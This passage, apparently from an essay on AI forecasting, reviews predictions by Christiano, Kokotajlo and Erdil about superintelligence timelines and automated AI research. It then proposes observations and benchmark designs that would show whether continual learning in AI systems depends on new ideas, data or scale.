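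Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, gave an even shorter timeline. In an interview that Patel (2026) published on 16 November as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Patel titled one chapter "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". He writes in his introduction that Christiano explains why people might have little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Sutskever instead pictures a superintelligence that is released as a talented beginner and learns by working.

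Christiano's forecast was partly based on METR's assessment. According to Mowshowitz's account of the interview, Christiano said that the reporting from METR and Anthropic was one of two large updates for him in the previous two months. The other was how well AI systems were doing in computer science and mathematics research. Treating METR's finding and Christiano's reaction to it as two separate pieces of evidence therefore partly double-counts the finding.

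In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), released on 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expected weaknesses such as needing enormous amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly", leaving systems that learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance that better software alone would produce such an explosion of progress within three years. He doubted that AI systems could speed up research that much with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data.

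None of these forecasts covers whether the ability will come from one idea or many, but under Kokotajlo's and Patel's, the answer matters less for how much warning people would get. If automated researchers tried thousands of small changes in a few weeks, people outside the laboratory might see the result as a single jump.

### Observations that would separate the readings

| Observation | Reading it would support most |
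|---|---|
| Scores on a shared test of fifty or more skills in sequence rise steadily as researchers combine known methods and use larger models | increments add up |
| A new learning rule masters unfamiliar tasks in about as many attempts as a person, while earlier methods stay far behind at the same scale | a decisive idea was missing |
| An existing design learns much better from feedback after training on records of people learning | suitable training data were missing |
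| Models with fixed weights and text notes improve at new jobs about as quickly as people do | nothing important was missing |

All four tests have to separate learning from prior ability, because a stronger model may do well on the fiftieth task without having learned anything from the first forty-nine. Running each system with and without its earlier experience, as Asawa and colleagues do, would separate the two, but a benchmark for skills would need many more tasks than theirs has.

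Erdil's forecast for 2027 is that AI systems will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games. The forecast is easy to check, but a system could meet it by practising each game millions of times or by reading a guide. Patel's version is more informative because it measures how quickly a system masters a game it has never seen. It would be better still to end the session halfway and give the system a related game in a new one. A model that had kept only a list of facts should gain less from the first game than one that had become a better player.

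The results may not fit one row. A new learning rule might work only after training on better data, and a combination of old methods might need one new part before it works at all. In either case, researchers could remove parts of the successful system one at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the Transformer, and measure how much of the gain disappears. They would need to test several model sizes, because a part that adds almost nothing in a small model could produce most of the gain in a large one.
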